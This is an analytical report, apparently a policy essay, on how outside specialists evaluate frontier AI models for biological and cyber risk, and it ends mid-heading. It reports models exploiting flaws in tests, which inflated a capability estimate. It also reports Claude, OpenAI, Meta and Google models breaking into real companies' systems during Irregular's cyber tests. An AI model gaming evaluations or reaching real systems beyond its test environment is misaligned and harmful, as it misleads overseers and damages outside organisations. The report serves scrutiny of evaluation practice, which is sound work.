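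Even with financial independence, governments and developers may share blind spots. OpenAI already uses the Virology Capabilities Test to decide whether a model is High. If the Commission also runs the test, it can check that OpenAI reported the score honestly, but it won't discover dangers that the questions leave out. The contracts partly address this by including new evaluation tools that only the Commission will have, according to AuftragSelect's copy of the tender, *artificial intelligence act*. But to find dangers that SecureBio's existing tests miss, the Commission would need some of the new tools to come from people who didn't write those tests.

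## Can a developer borrow a specialist's tests or experts instead?

A developer can use a specialist's knowledge without giving outsiders its model for a full evaluation. Meta ran SecureBio's question sets itself, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on scientists' unpublished laboratory data, and Anthropic brought in individual experts to work with its models. Outsiders can also review tests the developer has already run. These arrangements can retain much of a specialist's expertise, but the developer still decides how to run the test and which result would count as dangerous.

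### Running a specialist's questions

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a fairly small coding model whose weights anyone can download. Meta ran three of SecureBio's question sets on this model and on three existing open-weight models.

| Test | Human experts | Code World Model | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (101 text-only questions) | 22.0% | 23.8% | 25.7% | 27.3% | 40.7% |
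| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.0% | 31.2% | 33.2% | 39.4% | 48.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33.0% | 32.7% | 38.5% | 41.8% | 47.4% |

Code World Model did about as well as human experts on all three sets. Meta still judged that releasing it was unlikely to add meaningfully to the risk, because people could already download models that did as well or better. The scores have wide margins of error, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was clearly ahead on every set.

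OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all use SecureBio's virology questions, but they don't share a standard for judging the scores. OpenAI's threshold is 31%, while Anthropic treats a score as notable once it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%. Meta's Code World Model scored 23.8%, which would be notable by Anthropic's standard but below OpenAI's threshold. The comparison is approximate because Meta used only the questions without images.

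Meta's standard makes sense for a weak model, since an attacker would have little reason to choose that model over a stronger one. But the standard depends on other companies having tested their stronger models properly. It also requires a fair comparison, and Meta did not retrain Code World Model for misuse, as an attacker could. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models.

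Meta ran an automated assessment, so it used SecureBio's questions but not the biologists who question a model for hours and read its answers. It got more help from Frontier Design, which worked with outside experts to write two private tests for Meta. For one test, the experts chose 15 low-risk organisms with properties similar to those of dangerous ones. They wrote 60 full protocols for obtaining, producing and scaling up these organisms, then turned them into 400 multiple-choice questions about predicting, correcting and finding missing steps. This method lets experts test practical knowledge relevant to weapons without writing instructions for making one. Code World Model scored 43.6%, and the other three models scored between 46% and 51%.

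Anthropic worked with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science to build two longer virology tests, in which a model has to design a complex process for acquiring a pathogen from start to finish. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. These tests capture more of the specialists' expertise than a question set does, because the model has to make the whole plan work.

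A developer that borrows a test also has to maintain it. Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test to support newer models' reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 59% to 56% on the old version and trailed it by 55% to 59% on the new one. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, which is fair when both models are so far above the experts. But a reader couldn't use either version to decide which of the two was better at virology.

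Grading can be a bigger problem. Anthropic also runs a SecureBio test in which a model designs DNA fragments that get past suppliers' screening and assemble into a virus. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop the test because the automatic grader can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would not produce a functioning virus. SecureBio ran a related test on Astra and had its own experts examine the best answer. They questioned whether it was practical. A developer that borrows only the questions and the grader needs its own biologists to make that judgement.

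### Predicting experiments that nobody has published

OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology concerns whether a model could help design something new. Question sets about known laboratory problems can't show that. Tests of design need a reliable way to mark the answers. In one test that OpenAI is retiring, other AI models judged how well a DNA design would work. OpenAI worried that a strong model could raise its score by reproducing those models' mistakes.

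The three new tests instead use unpublished results from real experiments, which a model can't have read during training. OpenAI kept a fourth test, from Dyno Therapeutics, on viruses used in gene therapy. The table gives the better score where OpenAI tested both Astra and a newer helpful-only model.

| What the model predicts | Data | Best score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells package DNA | 5,000 labelled examples; 1,100 sequences to predict | 0.528 | 0.600 |
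| How mutations change the human protein SHP2 | 411 mutations, with results shown for about half | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter cells | 3 coronaviruses and receptor proteins from 35 mammals | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus evolves | 30 days of daily genetic sequencing | 12.58 (lower is better) | 9.40 |

Each row uses a different scale. The virus-shell score measures how well the model ranks the sequences, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. The SHP2 score, R², is roughly the share of the variation in the results that the predictions explain. For the coronavirus test, OpenAI combines several measures into one score.

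In the evolution test, the model gives every possible mutation a probability and receives a higher penalty when mutations it considered unlikely appear. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages the penalty over the observed mutations, the gap of 3.18 means that the model gave those mutations a probability about 24 times too low to reach the threshold (*e*^3.18 ≈ 24).

Only the first score might be close enough to its threshold for a small change in the set-up to matter much. The newer models also made little progress on two of the tests, scoring almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 0.529 on virus shells and 0.43 on coronaviruses.

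The thresholds are harder to defend. OpenAI based the three new ones on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the evolution test, it also used a baseline that predicts new mutations from those that recurred in other runs of the experiment. For the virus-shell test, it also relied on guidance from internal and external experts. A survey can show what experts would find worrying, but not whether a model that scores 0.60 on SHP2 could design a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI gives only the final thresholds, so readers can't tell how much the 14 experts disagreed.

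Anthropic also tests models on Dyno's unpublished virus-shell data, but its bar is much lower, so the supplier of the data doesn't determine what a pass means. Anthropic considers a result notable if the model, using only its own reasoning, does better than a simple use of ESM-2, a freely available AI model of proteins. Mythos 5.1 passed. On OpenAI's version, Astra easily beat ESM-2's score of 0.288 but still counted as below the threshold. The comparison is imperfect because the two companies use different data and scoring, and Anthropic treats its result as an early warning rather than proof of a dangerous ability.

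The tests are also narrower than the danger they represent. In the coronavirus experiment, the academics studied existing spike proteins, added no mutations and used viruses that couldn't reproduce. OpenAI argues that a model that does badly on a constrained task such as SHP2 probably can't handle open-ended design. That seems reasonable for a model working alone, but it is less reassuring if an attacker has a laboratory and can make up for the model's poor predictions by testing many variants.

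### Anthropic's judgement on novel weapons

Anthropic relies more on experts' opinions than on numerical thresholds. A model crosses its novel-weapons threshold if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists, and still complete the whole process from designing a chemical or biological agent to releasing it. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed this threshold.

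Automated tests couldn't settle the question because Mythos 5.1 did so well on them. In another test from Dyno, the model is given RNA sequences with experimental scores but isn't told what the scores measure. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new high-scoring ones. Since 2018, Dyno has given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5.1's average prediction score was above the 90th percentile of those people, and one of its eight attempts beat the best of them. Anthropic considers this skill necessary but not sufficient for designing new agents.

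The judgement therefore rests mainly on the people who worked with the model, who described four weaknesses:

- It rarely offered ideas that experts considered new, and tended to return to the same design however they prompted it.
- It built on whatever the user proposed instead of challenging it, and played down practical obstacles until someone pressed it.
- It almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misreported what a real paper had found.
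- It gave confident figures that turned out to be guesses, and its laboratory plans ignored limits on space and staff.

Several of these mistakes are hard for a non-expert to catch. If a team still needs a leading specialist to find them, the model hasn't replaced the specialist. This is the best argument for Anthropic's conclusion. But the experts mostly used an earlier helpful-only version of the model. Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were more pronounced in that version and says this modestly reduces its confidence.

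One exercise supports the conclusion less well. Frontier Design gave five teams 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Each team had a PhD biologist and someone skilled at using language models. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

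That is uncomfortably close to what the threshold describes, although the exercise involved ordinary specialists and written plans, not world-leading specialists and working products. The exercise was also too small to detect a modest advantage for specialists. Even if the two specialist teams had come first and second, that result would occur by chance one time in ten.

Anthropic has also changed the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that it used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new threshold among the changes to its safety policy. In June Anthropic had already said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors,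 and that the case for ruling out the threshold was much less clear than for earlier models.

The new wording may be better, because it names a specific obstacle that experts can test, while "significantly help" could cover a wide range of assistance. But Anthropic raised the threshold when its models were close to the old one or arguably past it, and an expert who scores the model for Anthropic has no say in that choice. The change matters less in practice because Anthropic applied extra biology safeguards to Mythos 5 and 5.1 anyway.

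### Few experts, a small budget and no outside verdict

That September, outside critics agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably didn't cross the threshold, but they thought Anthropic had relied too heavily on a small number of experts, perhaps fewer than ten, to reach that conclusion.

The number of experts matters because a smaller panel is more likely to miss what the model can do. If one expert in ten would find a way to get world-leading help from the model, a panel of three would miss it 73% of the time (0.9³) and a panel of twelve 28% of the time (0.9¹²). Anthropic had only three chemistry experts, so their failure to find such help is weak evidence that the model can't give it.

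Expert panels are also hard to repeat as quickly as new models are released. Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 did not reach the novel-weapons threshold, partly because the model had not improved on several of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses.

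The critics also questioned the computing budget for the RNA task. People could spend two to three hours on it, while Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. Those tokens would cost at most $40 at the price of its successor, Mythos 5.2, far less than a skilled scientist's time. In a separate version of the task, Anthropic allowed 24 hours and two million tokens and supplied eight graded reports by an earlier Claude model. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure, so the shorter test had not shown the most the model could do, though the reports may have helped more than the extra time.

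This objection matters less to the September decision than the one about experts. Anthropic already considered the RNA score high and ruled out the threshold for other reasons, so a higher score would probably not have changed its mind. The budget would matter much more if a future model scored poorly and Anthropic treated that as reassuring.

The critics' most serious complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's biological and chemical risks. Anthropic did use outside judgement, since Dyno graded the RNA answers and Frontier Design ran the crop exercise, but it reported no outside organisation's view on whether the model crossed the novel-weapons threshold. By contrast, Anthropic had METR test the model for the risk that AI could automate its own research, and published the findings.

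The November tests of Mythos 5.2 partly addressed the first objection. Sixteen people took part in each of two planning exercises, compared with nine in the September exercise. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, the graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The teams had 16 hours, or two working days, which implies they worked about seven times faster with the model. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at identifying which ideas were new. Anthropic again concluded that the model was below the threshold.

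The blogger thezvi agreed with the decision but asked what result would have changed it. OpenAI's preliminary thresholds at least give outsiders a number to dispute. Under Anthropic's approach, each model can improve a little and still have enough weaknesses to stay below the threshold, and nobody outside the company can say in advance which weakness would have to disappear for a model to cross it.

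It is less clear whether the lack of an outside conclusion has changed. UK AISI, one of the outside testers that Help Net Security names, could answer the objection only by publishing its own conclusion about novel weapons.

### Reviewing the developer's evidence

An outside review can be the better choice when few specialists could repeat the developer's experiment, as when OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to estimate the worst case. OpenAI gave the reviewers the model's test runs and details of the retraining, then used some of their advice to improve the final retraining process.

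The quality of that review also matters to Meta, whose case for releasing Code World Model depended on comparisons with models already available. gpt-oss-120b scored highest on all three SecureBio sets. If OpenAI and its reviewers had underestimated what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, Meta would have been comparing its model with one that was too dangerous to release.

Reviewers can apply their expertise but can't try a better method themselves. Their independence is also limited, because OpenAI reviews and approves what outside assessors publish about their work, checking it for confidentiality and accuracy.

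A review can also cover the developer's whole argument that a risk is low. SecureBio published such a review of an Anthropic risk report. The review describes how an outside assessor could reach public conclusions if the company shared all the non-public data behind its judgement and answered follow-up questions. For Mythos 5.1, such an assessor could find out which scenarios the three chemists tried and why one of them found the model useless. Answering those questions would take much less time than testing the model again.

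A reviewer that depends on the developer for evidence can still disagree with it. For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR used non-public material from Anthropic to assess the company's claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, and found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the claim. A similar review of the novel-weapons judgement would answer much of the critics' third objection, even if the reviewer ran no biology tests.

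The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but had not asked for one. An audit ordered by the trust would be more independent than one the company's managers arrange, because managers could not skip it when a judgement was close.

### Trials in a real laboratory

Borrowed questions, expert panels and reviews do not show whether someone who gets good advice from a model can carry it out. A wet-lab uplift trial tests this directly by randomly assigning novices to do the same harmless laboratory tasks with a model or with only the internet.

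In its system card for Astra, OpenAI does not give the design or results of its earlier wet-lab studies. This makes the most direct evidence for the model's High rating harder to check than the question sets, for which OpenAI publishes scores and thresholds.

These trials need many people because novices often fail with or without help. Suppose that 10% succeed using the internet and a model doubles that to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about

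(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 196

people in each group, or almost 400 in total. All of them would need laboratory space, materials and supervision. Anthropic's uplift trial in chemistry had ten participants, who worked only on paper.

The cost is a good reason for developers to fund trials together. Three companies testing separately would need six groups of this size, or about 1,180 people. In a joint trial, one internet-only group could be the comparison for all three models, reducing the total to four groups and about 780 people. Joint funding could also make the results more independent, as long as the researchers controlled the design and could publish without the companies' approval.

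Even a well-funded trial would probably be too slow to keep up with releases, so developers would still need faster tests to decide whether to launch a model. They could use the trial to check those tests. For example, if novices with a model that scores far above 31% on the Virology Capabilities Test did no better in the laboratory than novices with only the internet, OpenAI would have good reason to reconsider that threshold.

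## How much access and time do specialists get, and who decides?

Developers largely decide which versions of a model a specialist can test, and for how long. SecureBio had about a week with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and only with versions that still refused many of SecureBio's tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, it also had a helpful-only version, so it could measure abilities that refusals would have hidden. Irregular typically has two or three days. Under an EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Congress is considering a bill that would require the largest American developers to hire licensed assessors.

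### What a helpful-only version lets a specialist measure

For SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, OpenAI switched off its biological filters, but both versions that SecureBio received still had their refusal training.

| Model | Versions SecureBio tested | Published access dates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Two pre-release versions, both trained to refuse | 2–9 April 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Several pre-release versions, including the likely launch version and a helpful-only version of it | None in SecureBio's summary |
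| GPT-6 Astra | A pre-release version, a helpful-only version and two configurations with safeguards | None in OpenAI's account of the tests |

Refusals caused the most trouble on ABLE, SecureBio's protein-design test. SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 at least 20 times on each task, twice as often as the other models, but the model refused so often that few runs were left to analyse. Adding runs is an inefficient remedy, because a model that refuses nine times out of ten would leave only about two of 20 runs to score. SecureBio could say only that GPT-5.5 seemed roughly level with other leading models when it answered.

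The biologists who questioned GPT-5.5 had the same difficulty. Two of them struggled to find the limits of the model's knowledge in the areas of virology they knew best, because it refused questions so readily. The refusals therefore wasted much of their expertise.

With Sol, the biologists questioned a helpful-only version, so they could judge its knowledge directly and reach a firmer conclusion about its value to experts than they had for GPT-5.5. The likely launch version of Sol still refused the highest-level planning steps in ABLE, so testing only that version would have left some of the same gaps.

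A specialist also needs a version with every safeguard switched on. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the filters off, so it couldn't use BioTIER, its refusal test, to measure how reliably the released product would refuse. It ran BioTIER on Sol only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of trusted organisations. Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best systems refuse more than 90%. The result came too late to influence the limited release, though it could still influence a wider one.

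### What fits into a few days

SecureBio's window for testing GPT-5.5 included six weekdays. In that time it ran four knowledge tests, BioTIER and two sets of computer tasks, and the biologists held their 22 hours of conversation. It could do so much because it had already built the tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt existing ones or rerun failed tests.

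A short window therefore suits dangers that the specialist already knows how to measure, but it works less well when a model does something unexpected. GPT-5.5's tendency to refuse a request and then partly fulfill it warranted a separate test, but a week leaves little time to write one.

Irregular often works even faster, with a typical turnaround of about 48 to 72 hours, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It usually runs thousands of simulations or more, on the new model and at least one other for comparison.

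Many simulations can run at the same time, so a tight deadline limits the length of each attack more than the number of attacks. OpenAI's own test of Astra on a hardened browser took 41 hours in total. A test that long would leave 7 to 31 hours of Irregular's usual turnaround for setup, checking the result and writing the report. Irregular hasn't said whether it tested Astra on this schedule. If it did, the schedule could help explain why Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

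Giving evaluators too little time can also make a model look more capable than it is. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had succeeded at some tasks by exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator who had to report before the review would have given the higher figure.

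Developers can save evaluators some time by explaining how to get the best performance from a model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the surrounding software condensed earlier work and kept the relevant parts. It now gives evaluators specific advice on elicitation and asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its coding agent. This is a useful minimum, but specialists who did nothing more would tend to repeat the developer's mistakes. For Sol, SecureBio received OpenAI's suggestions and kept control of its own methods.

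### Three levels of access and the EU Code

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the Code doesn't detail what each would involve. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
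|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Prompts and answers, written reasoning, versions from different stages of training, a helpful-only version, filters on or off | System prompt, outline of training data, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Adds further training on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks words, token probabilities and filter responses | Adds detailed test methods and tool settings | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
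| AL3, "white-box" | Adds full access to the model's internal calculations and filters | Adds full test reports, a breakdown of training data and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 fell short of even the lowest access level. SecureBio got no helpful-only version and less than a third of the recommended time. The evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 also had only about a week. According to the paper, published in January 2026, no developer was known to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

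This doesn't prove that any company broke the Code. The Code itself sets the figure of 20 business days, but only for most evaluations, so exceptions are possible. The case for requiring a helpful-only version before release is weaker. The Code asks for versions with the fewest safeguards when outsiders monitor a model after its release. Applying the same rule before release is an inference, based on similar costs and security risks. The inference is sensible, but a developer could read the Code differently.

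The extra access in AL2 can make tests more precise. Suppose a model answers a particular multiple-choice question correctly 60% of the time. An evaluator who asks it ten times will get an estimate with a standard error of about 15 percentage points:

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.15

If the evaluator can see the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer, a single query may be enough. This access saves fewer queries with models that reason at length, because different chains of reasoning can lead to different answers.

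Permission to train the model further could matter more in biology and cyber. A specialist could use it to weaken the model's refusals or to find out what an attacker could achieve by retraining the model. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, recommends this access when ordinary users can retrain the model.

There is less evidence for AL3. Researchers have used white-box methods to uncover hidden behaviour in models with public weights, but no outside evaluator was found to have tried full white-box access on a closed model. Deeper access also takes longer to use. SecureBio had only six weekdays to test GPT-5.5, and would probably have gained more from a helpful-only version and three extra weeks than from seeing the model's internal calculations.

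Longer windows also have a drawback, because a developer may change the model substantially during the 20 days, and the specialist then tests something different from what the public receives. It may be best to start early and leave time to repeat the most important tests on the final version. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows the benefit of retesting, because SecureBio could confirm that an updated version refused the task an earlier one had accepted.

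### Who sets the scope?

OpenAI gives outside assessors public or production-ready models by default, and offers helpful-only models or confidential information when a test requires them. OpenAI therefore makes the final decision about when they are needed. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says that access varies between developers, that companies often define the scope of testing themselves, and that nothing requires them to act on evaluators' findings.

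The cyber incidents of 2026 gave developers a reason to take more interest in how outsiders run their tests. In August OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope with testers and handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Irregular is planning to document each challenge's setup and assumptions with its customers. These agreements should make tests safer, but they could give developers more influence over which attacks a specialist tries.

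*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a written agreement covering access, security, independence and legal protection. It warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the assessment. It acknowledges that nobody can predict every kind of access an evaluator will need, so a good agreement would need a quick way for evaluators to request more.

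### Who controls publication?

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. SecureBio has its own rules, which build on AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions of an independent evaluation. SecureBio helped write the standard.

| Subject | OpenAI's published terms | SecureBio's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Offers money or free model use, never dependent on results | Accepts funding for some assessments, never dependent on results, and discloses it |
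| Methods | Outside teams apply their own | SecureBio chooses the methods and controls the analysis |
| Publication | OpenAI must approve it in writing | SecureBio writes its own report and shows it to the developer first |
| What the developer can remove | The excerpts set no limit on the grounds for refusing approval | Confidential business information, but not unfavourable results |

The two sides agree that payment must not depend on the findings. They could still disagree about disclosing the payment, because one of OpenAI's excerpts treats the contract's terms as confidential. SecureBio promises to state in every public report whether it received funding, so it may need OpenAI's permission to keep that promise.

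Publication is the more serious conflict. OpenAI's excerpts count the outputs of unreleased models, and an evaluator's work with those models, as confidential information. One excerpt makes an exception for results from a version that is generally available, but this doesn't cover helpful-only versions, which the public never receives. Specialists learn the most about a model's abilities from helpful-only versions, but OpenAI also has the most control over what they can publish about them.

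Suppose SecureBio finds that a helpful-only model is unusually good at getting dangerous DNA past a supplier's screening. Under SecureBio's rules, OpenAI could ask it to remove a trade secret from the report but not the score, whereas the published contract terms would let OpenAI refuse to approve publishing either. AEF-1 is a voluntary standard, so it can't override a contract that an evaluator has signed.

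SecureBio has published findings that OpenAI might have preferred to keep private, such as the weak refusals of the early GPT-6.2 Astra. In the GPT-5.5 report, it replaced hazardous details with general descriptions but still explained what the model had done. SecureBio also promises to say when a redaction materially affects its conclusions.

These reports are good evidence that OpenAI doesn't routinely suppress criticism. But they can't show whether it has asked for changes, and the public might never learn about a report it refused to approve. OpenAI could commit in its contracts to check reports only for confidentiality and accuracy, and to reply by a set deadline, while keeping most of what it says it needs.

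The terms may have changed since then. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists 4 December 2025 as the update date for AEF-1's first version, about two weeks after OpenAI published its excerpts.

### The developers' case for limits

Developers have good reasons to restrict some kinds of access. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyber attack. Someone who learned how to get past a developer's filters could leak the method. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. Specialists who work for several companies might also accidentally pass one company's secrets to another.

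Developers' staff also have to spend time setting up secure accounts for outside tests, answering technical questions and investigating problems, often just before a launch. OpenAI tightened security around Astra after the Hugging Face break-in, with encryption and stricter access controls for versions of the model. These precautions protect both the company and the public, because a thief could use a stolen model without its safeguards.

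Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks. An evaluator can use a model through a company's servers without receiving its weights. The company can limit each account to what the tester needs, record what the tester does and close the account automatically when the work ends. For the most sensitive material, evaluators could work in a secure room at the company. They conclude that developers can already provide AL2.

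They are less convincing about AL3, because some of the tools that would keep white-box access private are still slow or cumbersome. But the security argument is fairly weak against giving a biology specialist three more weeks with the same helpful-only model. The extra time increases the chance of a leak somewhat but doesn't expose a new kind of secret. The main drawback is likely to be the staff time required and, if testing starts late, a delayed release.

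### What US proposals would change

In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would require some companies to undergo outside assessment. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced it in July 2026. According to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, the government would license competing organisations to verify developers' safety and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved inadequate.

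The requirements would depend on a company's size. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, reports that large developers would need an annual independent audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier to assess, on a continuing basis, whether their frameworks were good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low.

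This would require the largest developers to hire an outside assessor, but they would apparently still choose which one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticises the present system for relying on companies' own tests or on assessors they select. A verifier that could lose its licence would have some reason to resist pressure from its client. A verifier would still need the right version of the model and enough time, and one without its own biologists or hackers would probably have to bring in a specialist.

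CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that a top OpenAI executive has endorsed the measure. Representative Josh Gottheimer considers third-party audits insufficient on their own and wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. Trahan has since revised the bill, which sets no binding federal safety standards and had not become law by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

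A narrower House bill would let federal evaluators ask developers for more information about how they use AI to build new models. It would also require federal pre-release tests to cover models' ability to do AI research, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. Developers could still decline to take part, and the bill would do little for specialists in biology or cyber attack.

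SecureBio has proposed using the government's buying power instead. Any model the federal government buys or deploys would need an independent biological evaluation, and developers that submitted their models for testing and dealt with the risks would gain some protection from lawsuits. This could reach companies that want to sell to the government, and it would not require a general licensing system. Virginia is considering a voluntary approach. A 2026 law directs a state commission to study whether expert organisations could check AI systems against safety benchmarks and award a seal of approval to those that pass.

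## What happens when several developers rely on one specialist?

When developers share a specialist, one mistake in the specialist's set-up can affect all of them. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all used Irregular for cyber tests, and models from all four companies broke into real organisations' systems during those tests. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023 and that it raised $80 million in 2025. A law that requires outside testing can't quickly increase the number of people who know how to do it.

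### A connection that neither company checked

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its own cyber tests in which Claude could have reached the internet (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). It began the review on 23 July, found signs of trouble that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. All three happened in Irregular's test environments, the earliest in April.

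Anthropic stated in its prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but Irregular's environment did have access. Neither company had checked carefully enough to notice the contradiction. Anthropic also set no limits on where the model could look for its target.

In the most serious incident, Claude gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, harmful software from the test ran on 15 outside systems. The first two organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything.

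Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts for METR to review. It explained on 9 September that its first search had missed a set of tests that also turned out to have internet access. The incident happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* adds that the task had become impossible and that the model tried eight times to end it, without success. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cyber testing, and found no other case as serious.

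Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts. The incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random 10% sample would have had only a 47% chance of including at least one of those six (1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47), and the reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem. Irregular explains that the incidents usually came hundreds of steps into a run. Ordinary monitoring software was little help because it also flags the attacks a model is supposed to carry out in a cyber test.

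### How the other developers found out

Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular informed all four developers in late July. The public took much longer to find out about the incidents.

| Developer | When it learned | When it told the public | Outsiders affected |
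|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 23–24 July, from its own review; fourth incident in August | 30 July and 9 September | Three organisations in the first three incidents |
| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August | One website |
| Meta | Late July, from Irregular | 5 August | One outside service |
| Google | Late July, from Irregular | By 19 September | Three companies |

Google's incidents took place in May. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to disclose them publicly. In ynet's Hebrew news report *גוגל*, Google says that the model stopped in all three cases and caused no damage, and that Google informed the affected companies.

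Irregular published an account on 14 August and said it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly, but Google had not yet commented. Each developer decided separately when to speak, so for more than a month the public could not tell how widely the fault had spread.

Sharing a supplier did help the developers. Once Anthropic had found the fault, Irregular could warn its other clients within days and repair the test for everyone. If each developer had used a different evaluator, the other three might have learned of the problem only from Anthropic's public post. But Irregular learned of the fault from a client, even though it had run the tests for all four developers and was in the best position to spot the pattern.

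### One fault or several?

Irregular says all the disclosures concern one issue, which came from a single test scenario. Its engineers had invented a name for a fictional company and checked whether it was in use, but they missed a little-known website with the same name. Because the test was reused, models from several developers mistook the same real site for their target.

Anthropic, by contrast, says that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and it describes the shared name in only one. Both companies could be right that there was one root cause if that cause was the open internet connection, but then the fault wasn't confined to one scenario.

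The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) points out that Irregular did not say how many attacks on real systems there were. It cites Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who accused the company of making several break-ins sound like one. Treating the fault as a single issue makes sense when deciding what to repair, but outsiders need to know how many runs and organisations it involved to judge the harm.

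The parties also disagree about why the connection was open. Irregular says it was unintentional, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. But a source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* says the tests had internet access to make them realistic, and that the companies hadn't fully agreed on how to run them.

The right remedy depends on why the connection was open. If someone left it open by accident, a technical check before each run would have caught the mistake. If Irregular wanted it open while its clients thought it was closed, Irregular would have found nothing wrong in its own check, and the companies would have had to compare their plans to find the conflict.

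### UK AISI opened the connection on purpose

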